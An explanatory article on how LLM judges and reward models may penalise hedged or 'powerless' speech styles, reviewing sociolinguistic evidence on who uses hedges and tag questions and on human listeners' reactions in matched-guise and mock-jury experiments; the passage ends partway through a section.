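# Style penalties in automated evaluation and their unequal effects on speakers

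## What is a style penalty, and how do automated evaluators score language?

Automated evaluation of language is the use of software to grade writing or speech. The software is now often a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs score interview answers and essays, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes automatic grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure what AI systems can do (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). A *style penalty* is the drop in score when the wording of a text changes but its content does not. If one group of speakers uses the penalised wording more than another, the penalty can lower that group's average score.

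Suppose an interviewer asks two software engineers why a web page has become slow. One answers, "The database query has no index. I would add one and time the page again." The other answers, "I think the database query has no index, so I'd probably, um, add one and time the page again." Both identify the same fault and propose the same repair and check. How should a fair scorer rate them?

If the score is meant to measure knowledge of databases, both should probably get the same mark. However, "I think" may be a habit of politeness, or it may be an honest report that the engineer is only 70% sure. An employer could reasonably want to know which it is, but the words alone don't show that.

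### The features of speech in question

A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a claim. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) sorts hedges into lexical hedges ("I think", "perhaps"), modal qualifiers ("might", "could"), approximators ("sort of", "relatively") and uncertainty markers ("it seems like"). A tag question is a short question added to a statement. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) gives the example "It's a beautiful day, isn't it?" An intensifier is an adverb such as "very" or "so" that adds force but little content, as in "That report was so hard." Hesitation forms ("uh", "um", "well") fill a pause and carry no meaning of their own.

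Studies define these categories differently. Leaper and Robnett have a separate category for expressions of uncertainty, such as the disclaimer "I'm not sure if this is right, but", which other researchers would count as hedges. So two papers on "hedging" may have tested different things.

*Powerless style* is a name for a combination of these features. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) coined the term in *The Power of Language* for a way of speaking they heard from witnesses in court. They also included polite forms ("sir", "please") and a questioning intonation on plain statements. When asked how long the ambulance took, a witness using this style answers "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes". In the version without these features, the answer is "Twenty minutes." The label is not a judgment of the speaker. *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies*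 adds fillers like "you know" to the features of a "prototypically" powerless message. An experiment that varies all these features at once can't show which of them caused an effect.

Applying this vocabulary to software instead of courtrooms raises two problems. First, a written transcript loses intonation and includes "um" only if the transcriber keeps it, so an evaluator that reads text receives fewer features of the style than a jury hears. Second, intensifiers are classified differently. Conley and colleagues list "definitely" among the powerless features, because a speaker who uses it constantly may sound unconvincing without it. Research on language models classifies a word like "certainly" as a *strengthener*, an expression of certainty, as opposed to *weakeners* such as "I'm not sure".

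### How an LLM judge scores a text

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade text. The prompt usually contains the task, the criteria, the text to grade and the format of the reply. Kharchenko and colleagues wrote one for job interviews. They give the model the interview question, the candidate's answer and a category such as problem solving or initiative, and ask for a rating from 1 to 5 "based on clarity, relevance, and depth". A rubric defines the marks. A 5 is a perfect answer in which all the examples are good, a 3 shows competence on familiar procedures and has some good examples, and a 1 fails to show competence and has no good examples. The model writes out its reasoning and its rating. After ten questions, another prompt gathers the answers, ratings and reasons, and the model, now in the role of hiring manager, decides whether to advance the candidate, advance them with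 reservations, or not advance them.

That rubric doesn't mention hedging, but style can legitimately affect the score because "clarity" is a criterion and verbal communication is one of the ten categories. The final decision also takes into account the earlier ratings and the reasons for them, so a point lost for phrasing on question two also affects that decision.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text, so when it reaches the rating it has a probability $p(k)$ for each mark $k$ from 1 to 5. Suppose it assigns 0.9 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 3 for the plain answer, and 0.6 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 3 for the hedged one. Many users set the model to always take its most likely option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this setting (a "temperature" of 0) as a common trick for making a judge's ratings less variable. Both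 answers then get a 4, so the ratings show no penalty for hedging, although the expected score, $\sum_k k\,p(k)$, is 3.9 for the plain answer and 3.6 for the hedged one. When two marks are almost equally likely, however, a tiny shift in probability can lower the rating by a full point.

An automated judge can grade one text by itself, which is called pointwise scoring, or read two texts and choose the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences for training models, and pointwise scoring with rubric-based grading and educational feedback, so a student or job candidate is more likely to encounter pointwise scoring. Lambert reproduces an influential pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider,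 and allows a verdict of A, B or a tie. It includes explicit warnings against favouring a response for its position, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it, but no such warning about hedging, dialect or grammar.

The warning about position does not remove the problem, and careful researchers don't rely on it. In the pairwise experiments of *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers averaged the results. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also lists true/false and multiple-choice formats, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes judges that receive a reference answer to grade against. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, point out that no standards govern any of these choices. The term "LLM judge" covers all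 of these designs, and a finding about one combination of prompt, scale and model may not apply to another.

### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model also gives a text a number, but it learns to do so from examples and needs no written criteria. Developers take a prompt, have a language model write two responses, and have a person (sometimes another model) choose the better one. They train the reward model on a large collection of these choices. Lambert describes the usual construction, in which developers start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single score, $r$.

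What ties the scores to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has some hidden strength and that each observed choice is noisy evidence about those strengths. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(a)-r(b))\big)}$$

The probability that $a$ wins depends only on the difference between its score and $b$'s. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% when $a$ leads by 1 and about 88% when $a$ leads by 2.

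Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible by minimising the "loss", $-\log P$, over all the pairs, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the response people chose. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, which leaves little to correct, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, which leads to a large correction.

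The preference data record which response annotators chose, but not why. If annotators tended to pick the more assertive of two responses, scoring assertive wording higher reduces the loss, whatever their reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that preference labels are judgments made under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The scores matter because developers then train chatbots to earn higher ones.

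A reward score has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves each probability in the formula unchanged. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves them unchanged, because the formula only compares responses to the same prompt. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

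Some reward models instead learn by regression, predicting the ratings that annotators gave to single responses. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares the two methods. Others, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls generative reward models, write a critique of the response and then derive a score from it. These differ from LLM judges mostly in their training, and Lambert puts the two under one heading.

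### The style penalty, defined

Write $s(x,y)$ for the score that an evaluator gives to text $y$ in reply to question $x$. A matched pair consists of two versions of one text, $y_{\text{plain}}$ and $y_{\text{styled}}$, with the same content and different style. The style penalty is the expected difference in score within such pairs:

$$\text{style penalty} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s(x,y_{\text{plain}}) - s(x,y_{\text{styled}})\,\big]$$

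A positive penalty means that the evaluator scores the styled version lower than the plain one. For a judge that rates from 1 to 5, the penalty is measured in points. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the difference in scores is better expressed as a probability. If the plain version scores 0.5 higher, the model gives it a 62% chance of being the preferred response, compared with 50% if the scores were equal. For a pairwise judge, the equivalent is how often the plain version wins, over both orders, compared with 50%.

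The definition above compares pairs of texts because a difference between group averages can reflect other attributes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of what reward models respond to, gives an example. If the negative reviews in a dataset also happen to have more typos, comparing the average reward of negative and positive reviews measures the typos along with the sentiment, and may show a large "effect" of sentiment on a reward model that ignores sentiment. *RATE* defines the effect of an attribute as the expected change in reward if that attribute changed and everything else stayed fixed. The definition above is the same idea with the sign reversed. The same problem arises with interviews. If real transcripts are sorted into hedged and plain and their average marks are compared, the difference will partly reflect the fact that people who don't know the answer probably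 hedge more, so a scorer that ignores style could still show a big gap. Reward models also require pairs because the arbitrary constant attached to each prompt cancels only when both texts answer the same prompt.

Which texts the pairs start from also matters. A researcher can add hedges to plain answers or remove them from the answers of people who actually hedged. Reber and colleagues treat the effects measured in these two ways as different quantities and see no reason to expect them to match. Removing hedges is more relevant to how many points people who hedge lose, though adding them is easier.

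Good pairs of answers are hard to write. Kharchenko and colleagues rightly require that both versions convey identical information and equal competence and differ only in the feature under test, but some of their published examples don't meet this standard. In a pair about balancing several projects, only the plain answer mentions using task management tools, so a scorer might prefer it for the extra detail. In another pair, the hedged answer says Big-O notation (a way to express how an algorithm's running time grows) is "mainly" about the worst case, while the plain answer leaves out the qualification. Programmers also use the notation for average cases, so the hedge arguably makes the answer more accurate.

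### A person's words and a model's words

The interview answers above are a person's words, or stand in for them, but much of the experimental evidence concerns text that a model wrote. For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, researchers inserted weakeners and strengtheners into model outputs whose correctness they already knew. In one pair, the task is to find the first prime number above 50. One output gives 53, prefaced by "I'm not sure", and the other gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". A judge that picks 51 has made a mistake, because 51 is 3 times 17.

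Interview answers can rarely be checked that way. "What is your greatest strength?" has no reference answer, and a hedge in the reply qualifies a claim about oneself. A style penalty can also lose a candidate a job. A chatbot has no gender or first language, and the concern is that training on evaluators' scores will make it stop expressing uncertainty. Experiments on model-written text are therefore good evidence about whether an evaluator responds to wording, but much weaker evidence about how many points a nervous applicant would lose, particularly when the evaluator is a reward model built to score chatbot replies.

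### Three questions that people run together

Matched pairs can show whether an evaluator reacts to the style, even without information about who talks that way.

A *group gap* is a difference in average score between groups of speakers that comes from style. It can arise only if the evaluator reacts to the style and the groups differ in how much they use it. The evidence on whether groups differ comes from recordings and transcripts of real speech, with no evaluator involved. Suppose a judge takes off half a point for every "um". If all groups say "um" equally often in answers of the same kind, they all lose the same amount on average, so the penalty doesn't favour any group, though it might be a silly way to grade.

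Measurement alone can't settle whether an evaluator's reaction to style is justified, because that depends on what the score is for. An "um" is irrelevant to a test of database knowledge but perhaps relevant to a test for newsreaders. One common approach is to check whether human readers share the evaluator's preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies this check to formatting by asking people to choose between responses with equivalent content, one in markdown (with features such as headings and bullet points) and one in ordinary prose. The reasoning is that a preference humans share may reflect real readability, while one that only the LLM judges have is bias. This seems sensible for bullet points but is much less reliable for speech, because human listeners may hold the prejudice at issue, and a judge that copied it would pass the check.

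## Who uses hedges, tag questions and other "powerless" forms?

### Lakoff's "women's language"

Most research on who uses these forms responds to *Language and woman's place* (1973), by the Berkeley linguist Robin Lakoff. Lakoff argued that an American girl who "talks rough" gets scolded, but if she learns to talk like a lady and avoid strong statements, people later take her speech as evidence that she can't make up her mind.

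Lakoff's 1973 article describes precise colour words ("mauve"), mild exclamations ("oh dear"), adjectives such as "divine" and "lovely", tag questions, rising intonation on plain answers, and requests softened several times ("Will you please close the door?"). Her 1975 book added hedges and unusually correct grammar. Later researchers compiled their own lists from her writings. The list in *"Women's Language" in Supreme Court Oral Arguments* (Núñez, Williams and colleagues, 2026) has twelve features, including hesitation forms, heavy use of direct quotation and a lack of humour. Only some of these features would plausibly lower an interview candidate's score, and the correct grammar would probably raise it.

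Lakoff relied on her own speech, that of her acquaintances, television and her intuitions as a native speaker, and didn't count anything. She argued that a researcher might have to record for a very long time before anyone said anything relevant, and would need intuition to interpret the recordings anyway. This is reasonable if the aim is to work out what a tag question means, but intuition is a poor guide to how often people use one. Lakoff acknowledged that women's greater use of tag questions was her "impression", for which she had no precise statistics, and she identified herself with an educated, white, middle-class group of speakers.

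Hall (2004), in *Language and Marginalized Places*, notes that Lakoff repeatedly characterised women's language as a stereotype. On that reading, her list describes how people expect women to talk, and it could be accurate even if women and men talked alike. These expectations probably affect how listeners react to a speaker, but measuring a gap between groups requires counting the forms people actually use.

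### Tag questions do several jobs

Dubois and Crouch (1975) tested Lakoff's claim that women use more tag questions by recording the discussion at an academic meeting, where men produced all the tags. One meeting is weak evidence about men in general, but it showed that Lakoff's impression needed checking. Cameron and colleagues also found that men used more tags than women ("Lakoff in context," 1988). In *Hedging but no "Feminine" Adjectives*, Taylor found that women used more tag questions than men in business-themed TED talks, but no more of Lakoff's "feminine" adjectives.

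These researchers may have disagreed partly because they were counting different things under one name. Janet Holmes, a linguist who studied New Zealand English, argued that the same form can serve several purposes, which a raw count mixes together. Two of Lakoff's own examples illustrate this. Someone who had taken their glasses off during a baseball game says, "He was out at third, wasn't he?" because they are unsure and want confirmation. Someone else says, "Sure is hot here, isn't it?" Both people already know that it's hot, so the tag is an invitation to chat. Lakoff saw the difference, and her claim about women concerned a third use, in which the speaker avoids committing to an opinion by adding a tag ("The war in Vietnam is terrible, isn't it?").

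A tag question that invites someone to speak can be a sign of authority. For example, a manager who already knows the answer might say to a quiet new colleague in a meeting, "You've worked on billing systems, haven't you?" to bring them into the discussion. Tag questions can also be hostile, as in "You didn't test this, did you?"

The same applies to hedges. Núñez and colleagues report that Holmes found no difference in how often women and men said "you know", but large differences in what they mostly used it for. Holmes also argued that a hedge can soften a remark out of concern for the listener's feelings, in which case it isn't evidence that the speaker doubts the remark. So two groups could use a hedge equally often but mean different things by it. A scorer that reacts only to the words would take off the same points either way, but the difference in meaning matters a lot for whether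 the penalty is fair.

Findings about tag questions in conversation may not fully apply to automated interviews. A candidate who records answers for software to grade has nobody to draw into the conversation, so the friendlier uses of tags may mostly disappear.

### Sex or social position?

O'Barr and Atkins (1980) offered a different explanation for Lakoff's features. They belonged to a research project at Duke University, and Conley and colleagues describe how it collected its data. With the court's permission, the team taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, during the summer of 1974, collecting more than 150 hours of speech. Observers trained in law and anthropology took notes at each trial so the researchers could later connect a way of speaking with the person who used it.

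O'Barr and Atkins coded the recordings by hand for Lakoff's features. Some women used many of them and others few, and some men used them too. The heaviest users tended to have low social status. Conley and colleagues report that poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to speak this way, while well-educated white-collar men and expert witnesses of both sexes did so relatively little. O'Barr and Atkins concluded that the features might be more related to "social powerlessness than to sex", and proposed renaming the style accordingly.

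The recordings don't fully separate the effects of sex and status. Female witnesses still used the style more than male witnesses, but women in 1974 were also less likely to hold the jobs that gave a witness standing in court. A researcher would need to compare women and men of the same status, with plenty of high-status women and low-status men in the sample. Conley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not exhaustively investigate who uses the style, since they were more interested in its effect on juries. O'Barr and Atkins thought that gender and social position "undoubtedly interact".

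They were also closer to Lakoff than the change of name suggests. Lakoff had written that words like "lovely" signal that the speaker is "out of power", and that they aren't basically feminine. She thought academic men and upper-class British men used them too, since neither had to seem interested in business. A speaker could therefore be "out of power" in her sense and still be rich.

### How large is the difference between women and men?

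Individual studies continued to produce conflicting results. Núñez and colleagues cite one by Brouwer and colleagues (1979), who found few differences between women and men buying train tickets, and one by Bradac and colleagues (1995), in which men hedged more than women while solving problems together. Leaper and Robnett's meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 29 such studies published between 1977 and 2008. The studies covered 3,502 adults in 39 separate samples. In every study, researchers observed people talking face to face instead of relying on what they said about their own habits.

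The result was a difference of $d = 0.23$, with women using more tentative language. Here $d$ is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{women's average} - \text{men's average}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

This is a small difference. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, about 59% of women use more tentative language than the average man, and about 41% of men use more than the average woman. Pick one woman and one man at random, and the woman will be the more tentative of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference at all. Leaper and Robnett put the overlap between the two distributions at 85% for a $d$ of 0.2. (Whether a difference this small would noticeably change who gets hired depends on the size of the style penalty too.)

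The estimate also depends somewhat on which studies are included. When Leaper and Robnett removed the most extreme 10% of samples, $d$ fell to 0.15, and when they removed 20%, it fell to 0.12. They had entered zero for six samples that had no significant difference and too little information to calculate $d$. Without those six, $d$ rose to 0.27. They found no sign that journals had failed to publish studies with null results.

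Among the individual features, the difference was smallest for hedges, at 0.15, followed by 0.23 for tag questions, 0.33 for expressions of uncertainty, and 0.38 for intensifiers. This variation could be due to chance, but it would be unwise to use the overall figure of 0.23 for an evaluator that reacts only to hedges.

Some circumstances made more difference than the choice of feature:

| Larger difference | $d$ | Smaller difference | $d$ |
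|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0.31 | Other adults | 0.10 |
| Research laboratory | 0.28 | Other settings | 0.09 |
| Conversations of 11 to 75 minutes | 0.37 | Conversations of 1 to 10 minutes | 0.19 |
| Groups | 0.43 | Pairs | 0.18 |

The comparison between groups and pairs fell just short of statistical significance. The first two rows may describe a single effect, because researchers observed every undergraduate sample in a laboratory and most of the others elsewhere. Leaper and Robnett couldn't tell whether the student samples or the laboratory setting was responsible. They had expected the gap to shrink over time, but the year of the study made no significant difference.

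Most job applicants aren't undergraduates in a laboratory, which points to a $d$ of about 0.1. But an interview is an unfamiliar situation in which people worry about the impression they make, and Leaper and Robnett suggest that such worries lead people to fall back on gender norms. So I wouldn't be surprised by a value at either end of the range.

 

Arnell counted hedges in interviews and found similar rates for the two sexes, at 22.1 and 20.32 per 1,000 words. The difference is about one hedge in a 600-word answer.

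Leaper and Robnett also tried to test why the difference exists. If women speak tentatively because men have more power, the difference should be larger when women and men talk to each other. It was 0.21 in mixed conversations and 0.37 in same-sex conversations, so they favoured the explanation that tentative language expresses sensitivity to the listener. This evidence is fairly weak because only five samples, with 209 people in total, involved same-sex conversations alone. The 95% confidence interval for those samples runs from −0.12 to 0.87, so the true difference could be zero, or larger than any other in the analysis.

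The topic of conversation also matters. Nicholas Palomares, whose research UC Davis describes in *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, found that women are more tentative than men on some topics and less tentative on others. The gap between women and men might therefore differ between interviews for a software job and a nursing job, even with the same candidates.

### The Supreme Court transcripts

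Núñez and colleagues studied speech at the US Supreme Court, where every regular speaker is a highly educated professional. They searched the transcripts of 6,063 cases from 1955 to 2024, more than 66 million words, for fixed lists of hedges, intensifiers, polite forms and filler phrases such as "I mean". Women used all four more than men did. Their combined rate was 8.3% higher than men's, a difference of just over half a percentage point of all words spoken. That implies roughly 60 listed items per 1,000 words for men and 65 for women.

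Female justices also used the features more than male justices, and female advocates used them more than male advocates. Surprisingly, justices of each sex used them more than advocates of the same sex. Justices decide the case and can interrupt whenever they like, so if the features came from a lack of power in the room, advocates should have used them more.

Núñez and colleagues suggest that advocates rehearse for weeks and remove such features, whereas justices react on the spot. To test this, they isolated the turns that advocates open with "May it please the Court", which are probably the most rehearsed part of any argument. Advocates used filler phrases and intensifiers there at about half their usual rate. But they hedged nearly as often as elsewhere, so rehearsal doesn't obviously explain why justices would hedge more. Núñez and colleagues add that justices can leave their speech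 unpolished because they hold the power.

These results count against a simple link between the features and authority in the courtroom. In Durham, O'Barr and Atkins found a contrast between poor, uneducated witnesses and professionals. The results are much weaker evidence against that finding, because the Supreme Court transcripts contain almost no poor, uneducated speakers.

The word lists are another reason for doubt because they include common words that have other uses. The list of filler phrases includes "so" and "now", and the list of polite forms includes "have to". The 107 hedges include "would", "should", "could", "may", "argue" and "most". A justice who asks "Would the statute apply if the buyer could cancel?" scores two hedges for an ordinary hypothetical question, and asking such questions is a large part of a justice's job. Some of the difference between justices and advocates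 may therefore arise because justices ask questions and advocates answer them.

Núñez and colleagues excluded tag questions because they knew the form doesn't always signal timidity. Justices, for example, routinely add "correct?" to a statement about the law to turn it into a question.

The comparison between women and men pools all the years, so it mostly compares women from recent years with men from the whole period. Women took less than 1% of the speaking turns in 1955 and more than a third in 2024, and both sexes came to use the features more over those decades. The gap between women and men arguing in the same year could therefore be smaller than 8.3%.

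### Class, culture and second languages

The best evidence on class is still the Durham recordings, which cover one court in one summer. A witness stand is also an unusual place to speak. Experts who testify for a living are practiced at it, and a poor witness who says "uh, I guess so" to a lawyer might be much more direct at home or at work. Leaper and Robnett wanted to test for differences by class, ethnicity and culture but couldn't, because too few studies had included them. Their average of 0.23 may not hold for groups that those studies barely sampled.

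Culture clearly affects how often people use some of these forms. British speakers use tags like "isn't it?" far more often than Americans do, so a scorer that penalised these tags might affect British candidates more than women. Penelope Brown's *How and Why Are Women More Polite* (1980), a study of a Mayan community, suggests that differences between the sexes aren't confined to English, though it can't establish how large they are elsewhere.

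Indirectness is harder to count than hedging because it needn't involve any particular word. Deborah Tannen's research on a Greek-American couple (1982) traced misunderstandings between them to different habits of indirectness. If one partner asks "Do you want to go to the party?" and the other answers "If you like", they may disagree about whether that means yes, depending on what each has learned to hear in it. In an interview, a candidate who considers boasting rude might say "the team did well" about a project the candidate led. A count of hedges would miss that sentence, but a scorer looking for evidence of leadership might well mark it down.

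There is even less evidence on second-language speakers, and none of the counts above compares them with native speakers. They probably hesitate more when they have to search for a word, but they could also hedge less, because phrases such as "I'd be inclined to think" are hard to learn. The closest finding comes from Zambrano-Paff's (2011) study of how interpreters alter testimony in immigration hearings. According to Núñez and colleagues, the interpreters tended to add features of powerless speech, so a witness could answer directly in Spanish but sound hesitant in English.

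## How do human listeners judge these ways of speaking?

Recordings show who hedges, but researchers need listeners' judgments to find out how much hedging hurts a speaker. Researchers must also hold everything except style constant, since a nervous witness and a calm expert differ in much more than their hedges.

### The matched-guise method

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues studied how people in Montreal reacted to English and French by having them rate the same speakers in both languages. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes their description of the procedure. Lambert's team translated a French passage "of a philosophical nature", about two and a half minutes long, into fluent English, and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions. Students from the Montreal area, some English Canadian and some French Canadian, then rated the speakers. The listeners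 weren't supposed to realise that they were hearing each man in two "guises".

The linguist Harold Schiffman explains that the speakers have to pass as native in both varieties. If a speaker's English had a French accent, listeners would be comparing French with accented English rather than with native English.

Lambert's listeners judged the French guises significantly more negatively on most dimensions. The men and the content were the same in both languages, so the difference probably came from what the listeners associated with each language. The French Canadian students shared the preference for English. Recruiting raters from the group that loses points may therefore not make ratings fair, since those raters may take off the same points as everyone else.

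Matched pairs of texts apply the same idea to writing. Researchers have also used matched guises to compare dialects of one language and, more recently, to test language models. The method has limits, since four speakers is a small number and a bilingual person might read more expressively in one language than in the other.

### Status and solidarity

Later researchers sorted listeners' ratings into two broad dimensions, *status* (qualities such as competence, confidence and expertise) and *solidarity* (warmth, likeability and similarity to the listener). *Power of Speech Styles* (King, 2013) traces the distinction to a 1960 essay by Brown and Gilman about the Latin pronouns *tu* and *vos*. When one person has power over another, the subordinate uses the formal pronoun and is addressed with the informal one, whereas people who feel close both use the same form. English speakers do something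 similar when a student calls a professor "Doctor" and the professor uses the student's first name.

A speaker can be rated lower on one dimension and not on the other. A listener might think a colleague who says "I could be wrong, but" is less of an expert but nicer to work with. An interview score for problem solving depends mostly on status, while a score for teamwork might depend on both.

The setting affects which dimension listeners attend to. King had participants evaluate messages from people in different relationships, such as a boss or a coworker. Powerless language lowered ratings of the speaker's dynamism and control over the outcome when the exchange was mainly about who had control, but the effects were much weaker when it was more about getting along. King also describes Fragale (2006), which found that many powerless features went with *higher* status where people expected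 employees to interact a lot. Most earlier experiments used settings where one side judges the other, such as courtrooms. Job interviews also have this structure, even if the job itself consists of working closely with colleagues.

### The Duke experiments

Conley and colleagues used the matched-guise idea on their Durham recordings. They chose part of the testimony of a woman who had used the powerless style in a manslaughter trial. They changed the names, dates and places, cut the lawyers' objections and turned the case into a civil suit, partly so that listeners could award different amounts of damages instead of choosing between guilty and not guilty. Actors recorded the testimony, imitating the original speech as closely as they could, then again without most of the powerless features. The researchers also made both versions with a male witness, for a total of four tapes.

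In one of their examples, a lawyer asks whether the witness knows the way around town. The powerless answer is "Yes, I guess I do" and the powerful answer is "Yes." The witness has just testified to having lived there all their life, so "I guess" can hardly express doubt. The earlier example about the ambulance is less clear. The jury learns from "It seems like it was about" that twenty minutes is an estimate, but wouldn't learn this from the plain version.

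The woman's powerless tape contained 73 hesitation forms, 35 intensifiers and 22 hedges. With polite forms and questioning answers, the total was 138, or roughly one every four seconds. Her powerful tape had 17 such features, 13 of them hesitations. The man's powerless tape had 113 and his powerful tape had 22. The researchers deliberately made his powerless tape milder because they thought a faithful imitation of the woman's speech would fall outside the normal range for a man. The experiment therefore can't fairly compare the penalties for women and men.

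The listeners were 96 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina, 46 men and 50 women, who came to a laboratory in groups of five to seven. They learned that an ambulance carrying a critically ill patient had collided with a car, that the patient had died soon afterwards, and that the family was suing the ambulance company and the car's driver. The witness was a friend who had ridden in the ambulance. Each student heard one tape, took no notes, and individually answered questions about the witness on a scale from −5 to +5. The averages were:

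| Quality rated | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Every rating was lower for the powerless style. Across the five questions, ratings fell by an average of 1.8 points for the woman and 1.6 for the man, on a scale spanning ten points. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the tenth (how convincing the woman was) just missed it. The biggest drop was in the woman's intelligence rating. Students who heard the powerless tapes still mostly believed the witness.

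Erickson and colleagues (1978), members of the same research project, also gave some participants a written transcript instead of a tape. King reports that the powerful style made witnesses more credible and more attractive, with similar results for transcript and tape. ("Attractive" here combined ratings of strength, activeness, likeability, intelligence and power, so it mixes status with solidarity.) Participants also generally awarded more damages after the powerful version. This is the most relevant Duke result for software that reads transcripts, because the penalty didn't depend on hearing a voice. But the study used the same ambulance case, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the table above.

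Conley and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three sets of jury instructions, to try to remove the effect by warning people about it. A third of the participants heard a standard explanation of how to judge credibility. Another third also heard that ways of speaking often reflect a person's background, and that jurors should decide whether those differences in speech had anything to do with believability. The rest heard all of this plus specific examples, such as starting a sentence with "I think that" or ending it with rising intonation.

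Neither warning significantly reduced the penalty. With the standard instructions, the man's rating for being convincing was 3.95 in the powerful style and 1.74 in the powerless style, a difference of 2.2 points. With the most specific warning, the ratings were 2.76 and 0.19, a difference of 2.6.

The researchers concluded that instructions were unlikely to solve the problem, but the warning they tested was strange. They told jurors that a witness who talks this way might be cautious by habit, might not know what happened, or might be "deliberately evasive", and left them to decide which. Some participants may not have thought of evasiveness until they heard the warning. A plain instruction to ignore the style would have been a better test.

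The project also found that trying to sound formal could backfire. Some witnesses used what Conley and colleagues call hypercorrect speech, a stilted style with frequent mistakes in grammar and vocabulary. An ambulance attendant, for example, said "seventy-two hours" for three days and "comatose" for a woman who had only been knocked out. Actors recorded testimony in this style and in an ordinary formal one, and listeners rated the hypercorrect witness −0.09 for competence and the formal witness 2.19. Some of this gap may be a fair reaction to content, because a medical witness who misuses "comatose" has made a medical error. Still, choosing longer words won't necessarily help a candidate who worries about sounding uneducated.

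### Which features lower the ratings?

The Duke tapes varied hedges, hesitations, intensifiers, polite forms and intonation together. Hosman and Wright (1987), in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation*, varied only hedges and hesitations in a simulated trial. Speakers who used few of both were rated the most authoritative and attractive, and the two features also affected participants' judgments of guilt. So polite forms like "sir" and intensifiers like "definitely" aren't needed to produce the effect. But this result is for hedges and hesitations combined, so it doesn't show how much a few hedges would lower the ratings of an otherwise fluent answer.

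Bradac and Mulac (1984) compared the features individually and found that tag questions, hedges and hesitations were the strongest signs of powerlessness. Researchers have concentrated on these three since then. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) tested each of the three in persuasive messages and found that any one of them could make a message less persuasive.

If hesitations account for much of the penalty, scoring a transcript without "um" and "uh" reduces the penalty, but the hedges and tag questions remain.

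A listener can find a speaker less credible and still accept the argument, and studies of persuasion have had mixed results. Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, cite an experiment by Gibbons and colleagues (1991) in which the powerless style made the speaker less impressive but had no effect on attitudes. Three other experiments did find an effect on attitudes.

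Hosman and colleagues gave 115 students a written speech in favour of raising a university's parking fees to $100 a year. The speech made either strong or weak arguments, and the versions in the powerless style contained 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions in about 320 words. Style had a small direct effect on how the students felt about the fee and some indirect effects through the thoughts it prompted. The quality of the arguments also had a direct effect.

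They had considered three ways in which style might work:

- A hedge may be evidence about the claim. If the speaker seems unsure that higher fees produce better car parks, a reader has a reason to doubt it.
- Style may affect only the reader's opinion of the speaker. People sometimes agree with someone because that person sounds powerful, without thinking much about the argument.
- Style may change how the reader treats the arguments, for example by drawing attention to the weak ones.

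Each explanation came with detailed predictions involving how much a reader enjoys thinking, but the results didn't support them, so this experiment can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because the first explanation describes a reader who is using information sensibly, while the second describes one who is being misled.

The materials also make the small effect hard to interpret. In the powerful version of the strong speech, a professor says that fees and the condition of parking facilities were correlated "in virtually every case", while in the powerless version he or she says "in some cases". Anyone would find the second claim weaker, whatever they thought of hedging, because it reports less evidence.

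Studies also disagree somewhat about whether the medium matters. A 1998 experiment by Sparks, Areni and Cox found that the powerful style changed attitudes more on audiotape than in writing. But *Language power and persuasion*, a later experiment by Areni and Sparks with an imaginary electronics product, found that style influenced attitudes in print as well as on video. This later result and the Duke transcripts suggest that written hedges can matter to human readers, though perhaps less than spoken ones.

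### The same words from different speakers

Several experiments found that listeners reacted differently to the same words when they came from a different person, so the penalty may not depend on the words alone.

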